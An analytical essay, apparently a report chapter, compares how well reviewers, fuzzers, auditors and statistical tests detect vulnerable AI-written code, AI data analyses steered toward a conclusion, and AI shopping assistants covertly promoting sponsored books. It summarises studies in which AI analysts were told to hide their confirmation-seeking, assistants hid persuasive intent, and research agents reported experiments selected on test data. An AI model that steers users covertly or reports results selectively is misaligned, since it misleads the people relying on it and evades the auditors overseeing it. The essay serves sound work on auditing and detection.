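In October 2026, Yang, Lee and colleagues reported in *CyberDual* that three current AI code reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 planted defects.

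### Why these experiments have a right answer

A detection rate means little unless the researchers know which code is vulnerable. Braz and colleagues inserted the flaws themselves and, for the 2022 study, checked that two security engineers could find them. The benchmarks of AI-written code rely on running the code to determine whether it is vulnerable.

Before using a task, Zhao and colleagues ran its tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional tests and the security tests. The old, vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution. *CyberDual* also decided every case by running the code.

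The hazard in a faulty patch therefore comes from what the code does. If two reviewers disagree about the image library, one of them can open a file that triggers the overflow and watch the program write past the memory it reserved. They don't need to know who wrote the patch, why, or how many other versions there were, because none of that changes how dangerous the patch is in that program. Those facts can change how much trust a wage analysis deserves, even when the text is identical. A reviewer's chance of noticing the overflow depends on skill, effort and tools.

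SusVibes has a security test for each flaw because somebody had already found the flaw in real software, sometimes long after the developers had accepted the code. Nobody can write such a test for an unknown vulnerability, so the experiments cannot measure how often those are detected.

### What fuzzing and formal verification can find

It may seem wrong to call a vulnerability unrecognizable if finding it is a matter of skill, effort and tools. Better reviewers will find more vulnerabilities, and engineers also have two methods that do not depend on a person noticing anything. In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs, feeds them to the software and checks for failures. Formal verification involves proving properties of the software mathematically.

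For the image library, this objection is largely right, because a fuzzer might well find in minutes a bug that a careful reader had missed. Fuzzers often try extreme values and powers of two. A picture with a stated width and height of 65,536 pixels needs 2³⁴ bytes, or about 17 billion, which 32-bit arithmetic turns into zero. The program would then reserve no memory, and a tool that checks every write would report an error at the first pixel.

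But fuzzing a program means running it, so it isn't inspection in the sense used here. If a fuzzer finds the overflow, that is a good reason to add fuzzing to the review, but it doesn't mean that someone reading the patch would have seen the overflow.

These methods also need a specification, a precise statement of what the software must or must not do. The flaws described above need very different ones:

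| Flaw | Rule that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Overflow in the image library | The program never writes outside the memory it has reserved. |
| Unchecked amount | The amount is never negative. |
| Password in the log | No password ever reaches a log file. |
| MD5 | Passwords are protected only with algorithms on an approved list. |
| Early answer in Django | The response time does not depend on whether the username exists. |

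The rule about memory applies to almost any program, so toolmakers can build it into their tools. The other rules depend on what the program is for. A fuzzer could enter a million negative amounts without reporting a problem, because the holiday program would accept each one and keep running normally. Somebody has to set the fuzzer to treat a negative amount as an error, and a person who has thought of that rule could instead add the missing check to the holiday program.

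Some rules are easy to enforce once they are written down. In *Less is More*, 26 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers missed a flaw that a text search for "MD5" would have found. The Django rule is harder to enforce because one fast response doesn't show that the code breaks it. A tester has to compare response times for usernames that exist and usernames that don't. Checking that a sponsor doesn't affect a recommendation similarly requires comparing several runs.

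Haynes describes a bug in Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. When a program copied an array, the compiler had to copy the data before storing the new length. If it stored the length first, the array's bounds check could pass when it should have failed, but only when the program assigned the array to itself. Haynes says every functional test still passes if someone restores the wrong order, because tests describe what code should do and seldom what an attacker must be unable to do.

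Formal verification covers every input, including ones that a fuzzer would never try, but it depends on the specification even more than fuzzing does. Suppose engineers try to prove that the image library always reserves at least width × height × 4 bytes. If the specification uses ordinary whole numbers, the proof fails and exposes the overflow. If they copy the 32-bit calculation from the code into the specification, the two match and the proof succeeds, even for a picture that needs 17 billion bytes when the library reserves none. They would then need the separate rule about memory to discover the mistake.

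Verification also requires specialists, and its result holds only if its assumptions about the rest of the system are true. A proof that the library is safe for pictures up to a certain size does not protect a program that lets larger ones through.

So better tools answer part of the objection, and vulnerabilities of this kind are better described as unrecognized than as unrecognizable. As toolmakers add more rules, their tools will catch more of these vulnerabilities. They will still miss flaws that break a rule nobody has written down, and some inputs and pieces of code will go unexamined because nobody has had the time.

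### What a passed review is worth

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 changes to a program and 20 of them are vulnerable. A reviewer that catches 90% of vulnerable changes stops 18 and lets 2 through. If it also accepts all 980 sound changes, one in 491 accepted changes is vulnerable. Before the review it was one in 50, so an accepted change is about ten times less likely to be vulnerable than an unreviewed one.

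The result would be much worse if reviewers detected the vulnerabilities only as often as reviewers in *Less is More* detected the password in the log. Reviewers told to look for security problems would miss about 11 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and those without instructions would miss about 19.

Even if the reviewer catches 90% of vulnerable changes, the program as a whole is probably still vulnerable. If the reviewer's misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 vulnerabilities is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, the reviewer would need to catch about 99.7% of vulnerable changes. An attacker may need only one that was missed. The 982 accepted changes all have the same verdict, so the team can't tell from the review which two are vulnerable.

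The chance that an accepted change is secure also depends on how many changes were vulnerable before review. Of the 156 working patches that Fable 5.1 wrote in Endor Labs' test, 89 failed the security tests. The same reviewer, which catches 90% of vulnerable changes, would accept about 9 of these along with the 67 secure ones, so about 12% of the accepted patches would be vulnerable. To estimate how safe an accepted change is, a team needs to know both its reviewer's catch rate and roughly how often its AI system writes vulnerable code.

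A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches vulnerabilities the first one misses. If the second also catches 90%, and its misses are independent of the first one's, the expected number of vulnerabilities left among the 1,000 changes falls from 2 to 0.2. If both overlook the same kinds of flaw, the number stays close to 2. Independence is harder to assume for deliberate attacks, such as the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression library, because an attacker can look for flaws that both reviewers tend to miss.

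Extra review also costs money. Generating Fable's patches cost $672, while Haynes estimates that human review of the 156 working ones would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. That covers one reading of each patch, but in *Less is More* more than half of the reviewers asked to look for security problems missed the password in the log.

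## Experiments on analyses that are sound one at a time

Running the wage analysis settles much less than running a patch, which can show whether the patch is vulnerable. All 32 versions of the analysis run correctly, and a reviewer would accept any of them. Many questions have several defensible analyses that can disagree with each other. Someone who sees the results before choosing an analysis can pick the combination of data, variables and statistical model that gives the answer they want, without making a mistake or inventing a number.

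The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that even an honest analyst who runs a single test may get a misleading result if the data influenced the choice of test. They called this problem the "garden of forking paths".

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Experts disagree even when nobody asks them for a particular answer. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds.

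Such disagreements are hard to trace to particular choices. In a similar 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. The features that Breznau and colleagues identified in the analyses explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### AI analysts with instructed attitudes

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with language models that could write and run code. Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. It then worked alone until it submitted a report and a verdict on the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues used four models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family, and three datasets:

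- the soccer data from the 2018 study
- a randomized trial, with the hypothesis that AI assistance makes programmers slower
- American election surveys, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely

They also gave each analyst one of five attitudes. An AI auditor then checked every run and excluded those with serious methodological problems or missing results.

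| Attitude | Instructions | Excluded, all models | Excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Suspect that the hypothesis is false and test it hard | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | Analyse the data rigorously | 23% | 5% |
| Enthusiastic | Expect the data to confirm the hypothesis, but stay transparent | 22% | 3% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most supportive analysis that is still defensible | 53% | 41% |
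| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning the purpose in the report | 57% | 48% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit, and Bertran and colleagues report the following results only for those runs. Analysts with the strongest confirmation-seeking instructions supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Averaged over the models, the difference was up to 47 points.

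The audit caught part of the problem. It excluded more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, and results differed less between attitudes after these exclusions. Some of the excluded runs had simply failed, since the Qwen models often cut their reports short or mixed up variables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a cleaner comparison. Its exclusion rate rose from 5% with neutral instructions to 48% with the strongest ones.

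But the auditor had more information than a reader of the finished report, because it saw the whole transcript of each run, including the code and its output. A user can also try again after a rejection. If 57% of attempts fail and each attempt is independent, a user needs an average of 2.3 attempts to get a report that passes.

The choices behind the gap look ordinary. In the programming trial, the strongly confirmation-seeking analysts removed outliers more often. In the election data, they tended to ignore the survey weights, which correct for groups over- or under-represented in the sample. In the soccer data, they calculated uncertainty less cautiously, often without allowing for repeated observations of the same player. A strict statistician might call some of these choices mistakes, so a tougher auditor would probably have narrowed the gap further. Removing outliers is harder to judge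 because it is sometimes right.

### Choosing one result out of many

A person with several finished analyses can also choose which one to report. If a claim is false and each of 14 independent analyses has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Someone who reads only that analysis would still see an error rate of 5%.

Real analyses of one dataset share most of their data, so the true chance is lower. If the people in the training scheme have unusually high wages by luck, most of the analyses will show a benefit, and otherwise most will not. For example, if the 14 test statistics follow a joint normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 29%. With a correlation of 0.9 it is about 13%, which is still more than double the error rate of a single analysis.

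These figures also assume that someone fixed the list of analyses beforehand. But an AI analyst can look at its first results and decide what to try next, as in an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026). They gave AI agents one of two opposing beliefs about each of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final answer.

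On immigration, the agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. The average gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. In the first round, the two groups produced almost the same results. The gap grew as they chose what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. For example, agents on both sides found in simple models that immigration was associated with lower support for welfare. An agent that believed this took it as evidence, while one with the opposite belief suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and adjusted for them, and a careful researcher could have done either.

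Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. Opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap 40% as large as on the real data. This gap must therefore have come from the agents' choices.

Reviewers passed most of the final analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 of them, with three people reading each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers read structured summaries about as detailed as a typical published paper, and they often disagreed about which analyses had a serious error. The AI reviewer's pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing beliefs on any of the four questions, so a failed review did not indicate which way an agent leaned. Similarly, in Bertran and colleagues'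 experiment, enthusiastic instructions led to no more exclusions than neutral ones, and only instructions to seek confirmation raised the exclusion rate.

### Audits of research code and data

Reviewers do better when there is a definite mistake to find. Early research on AI-made analyses mainly examined how people search for such mistakes. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check AI-made analyses. The analysts often began by working out what the AI had done, and checked whether the data made sense once they had noticed a problem. A selected analysis has no error in its procedure to prompt that second check.

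Later experiments measure detection rates. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a single-author preprint, Dong (2026) tested an AI auditor on scientific code, reported results and data tables. Another AI model generated the code, which counted as defective if it failed numerical tests written by scientists. Dong planted the faults in the results and tables.

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
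|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific code, flagged in any of eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reports with the same wrong result in every file | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables with one fault | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The false alarms matter as much as the detections. If one step in ten of a research program is defective, an auditor with the rates in the first row flags about 6 defective steps and 18 correct ones for every 100 steps it checks, so only a quarter of its warnings are right. But when Dong read the 12 warnings about supposedly sound reports, 8 had identified real errors in how the test materials were made.

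Simple programs and the AI auditor caught different faults. One program checked whether every number in a report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports whose files contradicted each other, but none of the 25 in which every file agreed on a wrong result. The AI auditor usually caught those by working out the answer from the code. Another program and the AI auditor together flagged 112 of the 140 faulty data tables.

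Auditors do especially well when they can probe a system instead of reading about it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried medical prediction models with planted flaws and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, covering 23 of the 24 models.

Access to the research process also helps auditors find problems. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied AI systems that carry out whole research projects and write the papers. Two of them favoured experiments that had scored well on the test data, even when those experiments had done badly in training or validation. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers was right in 51% of cases about whether they had this or other problems, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right in 74%.

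Tests with planted flaws need a flaw that people can agree on. *Tampered ML* (2026) alters experiment designs from published papers. Human reviewers choose the sounder of two designs, then judge whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential. Nobody could plant selection this way in the code of the wage analysis, because the code for the best of the 32 results is correct, so even an auditor that found every coding error and never raised a false alarm would pass it.

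### Reporting many analyses together

Repeating the analysis can reveal problems that a reader would not find by inspecting it. If the department asks for all 32 results, it will see whether the reported benefit is typical. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and a chart that ranks the results from lowest to highest is called a specification curve.

Miao and colleagues propose a number that describes where one result falls in such a collection. For a reported result t, the m-value is:

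m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t).

If the department received the highest of 32 different results, 1/32 of the analyses give a result at least that high, so m = 2/32, or about 0.06. Unlike a p-value, which describes how the result of one fixed analysis would vary with new data, the m-value describes how the result varies across different analyses of the same data.

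For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to collect 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the usual confidence interval of a single analysis. They also compared 897 analyses by human teams with this collection. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if they had been typical of the collection.

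That excess may come from selective reporting, as Miao and colleagues suggest, or the teams may have worked in ways that the agents didn't. About one in five human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced. A low m-value also doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that deals with a real problem in the data.

A multiverse analysis requires access to the data and a list of reasonable choices, and whoever writes the list can bias it. Lists written in good faith also have gaps. Balaji and colleagues cite a finding that a fixed list missed about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI analyses. Their method extracts the choices from the code of finished analyses, including those left out of the written reports. Even a complete list would not reveal an error that every analysis shares. If the wage data leave out everyone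 who failed to find a job, all 32 results may be too favourable.

### Registering the plan and disclosing the prompt

An analyst can also pre-register a study by publishing the plan before seeing the data. Pre-registration is the difference between the second department, which has a 5% error rate, and the first. It also keeps failures visible. Dong registered every study that called an AI model, so readers can see that five of the hypotheses failed by the criteria in their registrations.

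An analysis plan has to be detailed to keep analysts' results from diverging. When Miao and colleagues fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance, the results of agents with opposing beliefs still differed by a similar amount. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in all their main experiments, and support for the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 points. In a separate test, they gave AI analysts the full documented method of one team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates then clustered around the team's own, and the remaining variation came from details the team's report did not specify.

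Pre-registration also depends on the analyst not already knowing the results, which is difficult to establish when the data are public. One of Miao and colleagues' agents could try 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68, so a user could try many analyses first and then register the one with the most favorable result. The model may also already know the results. In pilot runs of the soccer task, Bertran and colleagues often saw AI analysts reproduce the published conclusions before opening the data.

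Someone who has never seen the data can still register a plan that favors one result, if they know which choices tend to produce which results. In Miao and colleagues' collection, analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country were much less likely to find a positive effect on support for welfare (odds ratio 0.11). Analyses that used the number arriving were more likely to find one (odds ratio 5.3). A reviewer might accept either measure. A registered multiverse analysis is safer than a registered single analysis because reporting both measures would expose the difference.

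Publishing the prompt would expose the crudest steering. The strongly confirmation-seeking instructions told the analyst to keep their purpose out of the report, but anyone who read them would see that the analysis had been steered. Readers would need a trustworthy record showing that the published prompt is the one the analyst received. The prompt also wouldn't reveal any bias that comes from the model itself, and Bertran and colleagues found that changing the model shifted the conclusions as well.

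A prompt also does not show how many runs the user threw away. Someone could give 14 AI analysts the same neutral instructions, publish the one favourable report and disclose its prompt truthfully. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of the whole research process for AI-generated papers. Those logs would reveal the other 13 runs only if the user could not leave them out, for instance because the company operating the model keeps its own count of runs.

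## Experiments on steering that readers do not notice

A shopper who asks an assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy can't tell from the answer whether a sponsor influenced it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the sponsored products themselves, at random. They then know which products the assistant is promoting and can count how often people pick them.

### One sponsored book in five

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored. The participants had agreed to take part in studies involving deception,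 unlike the Reddit users in an earlier covert experiment on AI persuasion.

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Near the top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the chat's display, neutral description | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Assistant has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
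| Labelled persuasion | Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Same as persuasion, with instructions to hide the intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Shoppers who used the search page did not pick one significantly more often than that. Instructing the assistant to persuade shoppers tripled the rate, and results did not differ significantly between the five models. When the assistant hid its intent, it was less persuasive, but shoppers still chose sponsored books twice as often as chance would predict. Since the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, at least one shopper in five must have chosen differently because of the promotion.

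It is less clear whether the shoppers were worse off. Each could exchange the chosen book for $1, and the share who kept the book did not differ significantly between the versions. When participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had genuinely convinced people, because most of those who had kept their book still kept it. But roughly two thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the catalogue's books cost $7.40 on average, so the exchange is a crude test of how well the books suited them.

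### What detection accuracy measures

After choosing, participants answered whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Their detection accuracy is the share of those products that were sponsored, and everyone who reported no bias scores zero. For example, someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Overlooking sponsored products doesn't lower the score, so someone who names one sponsored book and misses two others scores 100%.

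The 9.5% in the last row therefore mostly reflects people who suspected nothing. Only 14.6% reported bias, not significantly more than on the search page. But the conversations did contain clues for the few people who looked for them, since on average 68% of the products named by those who reported bias were sponsored, compared with 24% on the search page.

Only the warning in the labelled version told these shoppers to look for bias while they were choosing. Code reviewers in *Less is More* did much better when the researchers told them to look for security problems. A low score among shoppers who were busy choosing doesn't show that a trained reviewer with the transcript would do equally badly.

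The score for labelled persuasion is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have considered the labels when they judged whether the assistant was biased. Some may have seen the word "Sponsored" but not counted open advertising as bias. If so, the 35.1% score understates how many knew which books the assistant was promoting.

### How the assistants promoted the books

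Two of the researchers listed eleven techniques, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Salvi and colleagues then used three newer models to check all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion versions for these techniques, counting a technique only if all three models found it. They compared how often each technique appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and in descriptions of the other books in the same conversation.

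| Feature | More common for | Difference, persuasion | Difference, concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the shopper's stated tastes | Sponsored books | 65 points | 33 points |
| Caveats or discouragement | Other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, minimal description | Other books | 42 points | 8 points |
| Length of description | Sponsored books | 67 words | 29 words |

The assistants rarely gave demonstrably false praise, with a difference of 3 points in the persuasion version. They much more often made claims about a book's reception that the catalogue could neither confirm nor contradict, with a difference of 43 points. So, unlike the assistant that recommended vacuum cleaners, they did not restrict themselves to true statements.

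Making the other books less appealing appeared to matter more than praising the sponsored one. Caveats about the other books were most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the other books and then by links to the shopper's tastes. These are only associations, because the models chose their techniques in response to each conversation, and easily persuaded shoppers may have prompted different techniques.

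In the persuasion version, a reviewer who compared the five descriptions side by side could probably pick out the long, glowing one. Concealment made the differences smaller. Under chat placement, the wording barely differed, and only the order of the books favoured the sponsor. Even when a reviewer can see which book the assistant favours, this does not prove steering, because an honest assistant would also write more about the book it considered the best match.

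### Suggestions and edits that people accept

AI can also steer people through text they regard as their own. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased toward one side.

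According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. The effect was stronger than when participants read the same suggestions as ordinary text. The survey followed the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

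About three quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", though some may only have meant that each argument sounded fair. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which an impartial assistant might also mention. The bias came from offering arguments for only one side. Scientific American reported that participants also tended not to notice that their own views had changed.

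Writers should be good at judging whether a text expresses their own opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals, then edit AI versions until they reflected the writers' views. They changed the AI version in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%.

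About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed better educated and richer. The writers had said they would generally not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, rating the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100 on average.

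Nobody had instructed the models to have this effect. The effect is hard to recognize in a single paragraph because the 4.5 points are an average over thousands of paragraphs and many raters. A writer who finds one version slightly more forceful than the other cannot know how strangers will read it.

In follow-up experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more with real money and found their paragraphs more persuasive. The persuasive advantage was 2.87 points on a 100-point scale where AI had distorted readers' impressions most, and not significant where it had distorted them least. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the distortion causes the effect. However, AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and weak paragraphs are easy to outdo, which may explain part of the effect.

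Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several drafts and selecting the one with the least predicted distortion reduced it by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. This seems to be partly because the selected drafts also made the writers look less confident and less clear.

### Why warnings did little

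All three research teams tested warnings, and none found a clear benefit. Labelling the sponsored books and warning shoppers in advance reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels and warning may have helped somewhat. Even a 15-point fall would have left sponsored choices at twice the level expected by chance.

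Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias did not reduce its influence, whether the warning came before or after the suggestions. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but these writers edited the text no more often than the others and were just as likely to prefer it.

People who are warned that advice may be biased still don't know what unbiased advice would have been. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label on one of five recommended books knows to discount the praise for that book, but may still believe the caveats about the other four. By contrast, a code reviewer warned that a patch may be insecure can search for a specific flaw.

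### How well trained raters recognize manipulation

Other researchers have asked people to judge manipulation directly from a transcript. They usually report agreement between raters as kappa or alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether dialogues contained manipulation, with a kappa of 0.43. If raters called half the dialogues manipulative, two of them would agree on about 71% of the dialogues, compared with 50% by guessing.

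The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusations, denials and feigned innocence. Whether a denial is manipulative often depends on whether it is true, and a reader may not be able to tell that from the dialogue.

Researchers obtained similar results with other material. *CLAIM* (2025) covers courtroom dialogues and describes manipulation as inherently subjective. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored conversations with AI assistants, some of which pursued hidden incentives. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on 1,680 dialogues.

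| Source | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Five students, manipulation in dialogues | kappa 0.43 |
| *CLAIM* | Human raters, techniques in 100 courtroom dialogues | alpha 0.41 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Two trained raters, degree of manipulation in 17 conversations | alpha 0.61 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | AI judge and human ratings | correlation 0.57 |
| *CogManip* | AI judge and human ratings | correlation 0.46 |
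| Salvi and colleagues | Two researchers, eleven techniques in 75 book descriptions | kappa 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.46 means that the AI judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in the human scores. *CogManip* presents this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The scores are related, but a guard that relied on such a judge would often disagree with a human reviewer about individual conversations.

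Agreement is much higher in the last row because the raters had a more concrete task. They recorded features such as superlatives or a reference to the shopper's tastes, using definitions the two researchers had refined together. Agreement was lowest, at 0.67, for flat descriptions, where raters had to judge how much effort went into a text. People apparently agree more about what a description contains than about whether a conversation is manipulative.

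Raters can also agree on a label that is wrong. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) trained student raters and kept only those who scored at least 85% on a test of 100 dialogues. But the answer key came from earlier raters, so the test shows that the students applied the label as others had. A tester can run the image library to see whether it overflows, but there is no comparable way to find out whether a conversation is manipulative.

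Researchers who assign the hidden incentives at least know which assistants had one. Human raters in *The Hidden Puppet Master* scored conversations on whether the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive, giving manipulative assistants an average of 4.54 out of 5 and the controls 1.42. This is good evidence that some hidden incentives leave visible traces, although the sample was small. In a more demanding test, expert raters would receive a mix of unlabelled transcripts from Salvi and colleagues' concealed version and from an assistant without a sponsor, and try to identify which were which.

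### Techniques, intentions and effects

The disagreement between raters may come partly from the concept of manipulation itself, which different accounts define by a text's techniques, the intention behind it or its effect on the reader.

Defining manipulation by its techniques suits inspection best, because a reviewer can look for those techniques. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) listed eight techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy, investment or health choice. Some assistants were told to use manipulative techniques. Others had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and were told not to deceive.

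In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of the manipulative techniques in 30.3% of responses from assistants instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from assistants given a hidden goal without that instruction. A reviewer who searched for these techniques would have passed 91% of the responses from the second group. Both groups changed people's views on policy more than one-sided information cards did, with no significant difference between the groups. Results varied in the other areas, where instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's beliefs about investments and reversed more people's preferences about health supplements. Overall, how often a model used the techniques did not consistently predict its success.

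An assistant that persuades without these techniques may be giving good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, so whether a text is manipulative depends partly on the intention behind it. They cite the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state", such as a groundless fear. On this view, a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even if it fails.

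The same sentence can be fair advice from one source and steering from another, depending on the source's intention. "This book suits your taste for slow-burning thrillers" is helpful from an assistant that has compared all five books. If the assistant would have found a similar link for whichever book had a sponsor, the sentence gives the shopper a false impression of how the assistant chose. But intention is hard to attribute to a model, and a reviewer may have to look for it in the operator's instructions. Judging by intention also misses Röttger and colleagues' result, where nobody intended the writers to look more extreme, and cases such as the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

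Definitions based on effects cover such cases. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. A court can try to establish that harm or its likelihood, but a single sponsored book would hardly qualify. Effects also depend on the reader. The same paragraph may change one person's mind and not another's, so a reviewer can't determine its effect just by reading it.

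Whether the vacuum cleaner recommendation counts as steering depends on the account used. It contains no fear, urgency or false claim, so a search for techniques would probably find nothing. It is steering in intention, because the operator gave an instruction to favour the sponsor. Its effect depends on whether the shopper would otherwise have bought the better machine. The definition used here combines intention and effect, since the text must influence the reader for a reason the reader isn't told. Techniques are still useful evidence, and false claims are objectionable whoever makes them, but a text may steer without using any of them.

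### Counting choices instead of reading texts

An auditor who knows which products are sponsored can detect steering without judging the text. In the book experiment, shoppers unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The auditor counts sponsored choices and tests whether the true rate differs from 20%. This simple test is related to the noninterference test, which checks whether the sponsor affects the answer.

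The number of choices needed depends on how strong the steering is. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting real steering. The standard approximation is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the rate without steering and p₁ is the rate with it. For concealed persuasion, p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.407. The numerator is 1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.491, or about 1.197. Dividing it by 0.207 gives 5.78, which squared is 33.4, so the auditor needs about 34 choices. About 7 would be sponsored by chance, and about 14 under concealed persuasion.

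Weaker steering takes many more choices to detect. For chat placement, where 26.8% of choices were sponsored, detection would take about 290 choices by the same formula. Of these, 58 would be sponsored by chance and 78 with the placement effect. The choices must also be independent, so 34 purchases by one loyal customer would not be enough.

The test measures shoppers' choices, so it can't identify which texts steered their readers. If 41 of 100 shoppers choose a sponsored book, when about 20 would be expected to do so without steering, the auditor can conclude that the assistant steers people but can't tell which of the 41 it steered.

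Real sponsors are also not chosen at random. A popular vacuum cleaner may sell well without promotion, so the auditor would also have to measure the baseline by giving a second group of shoppers the same assistant without the sponsorship. The auditor would then need about 77 shoppers in each group to distinguish 40.7% from 20%, and would need the operator's cooperation, because only the operator can be sure that the sponsorship is off.

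## Cases from systems in use

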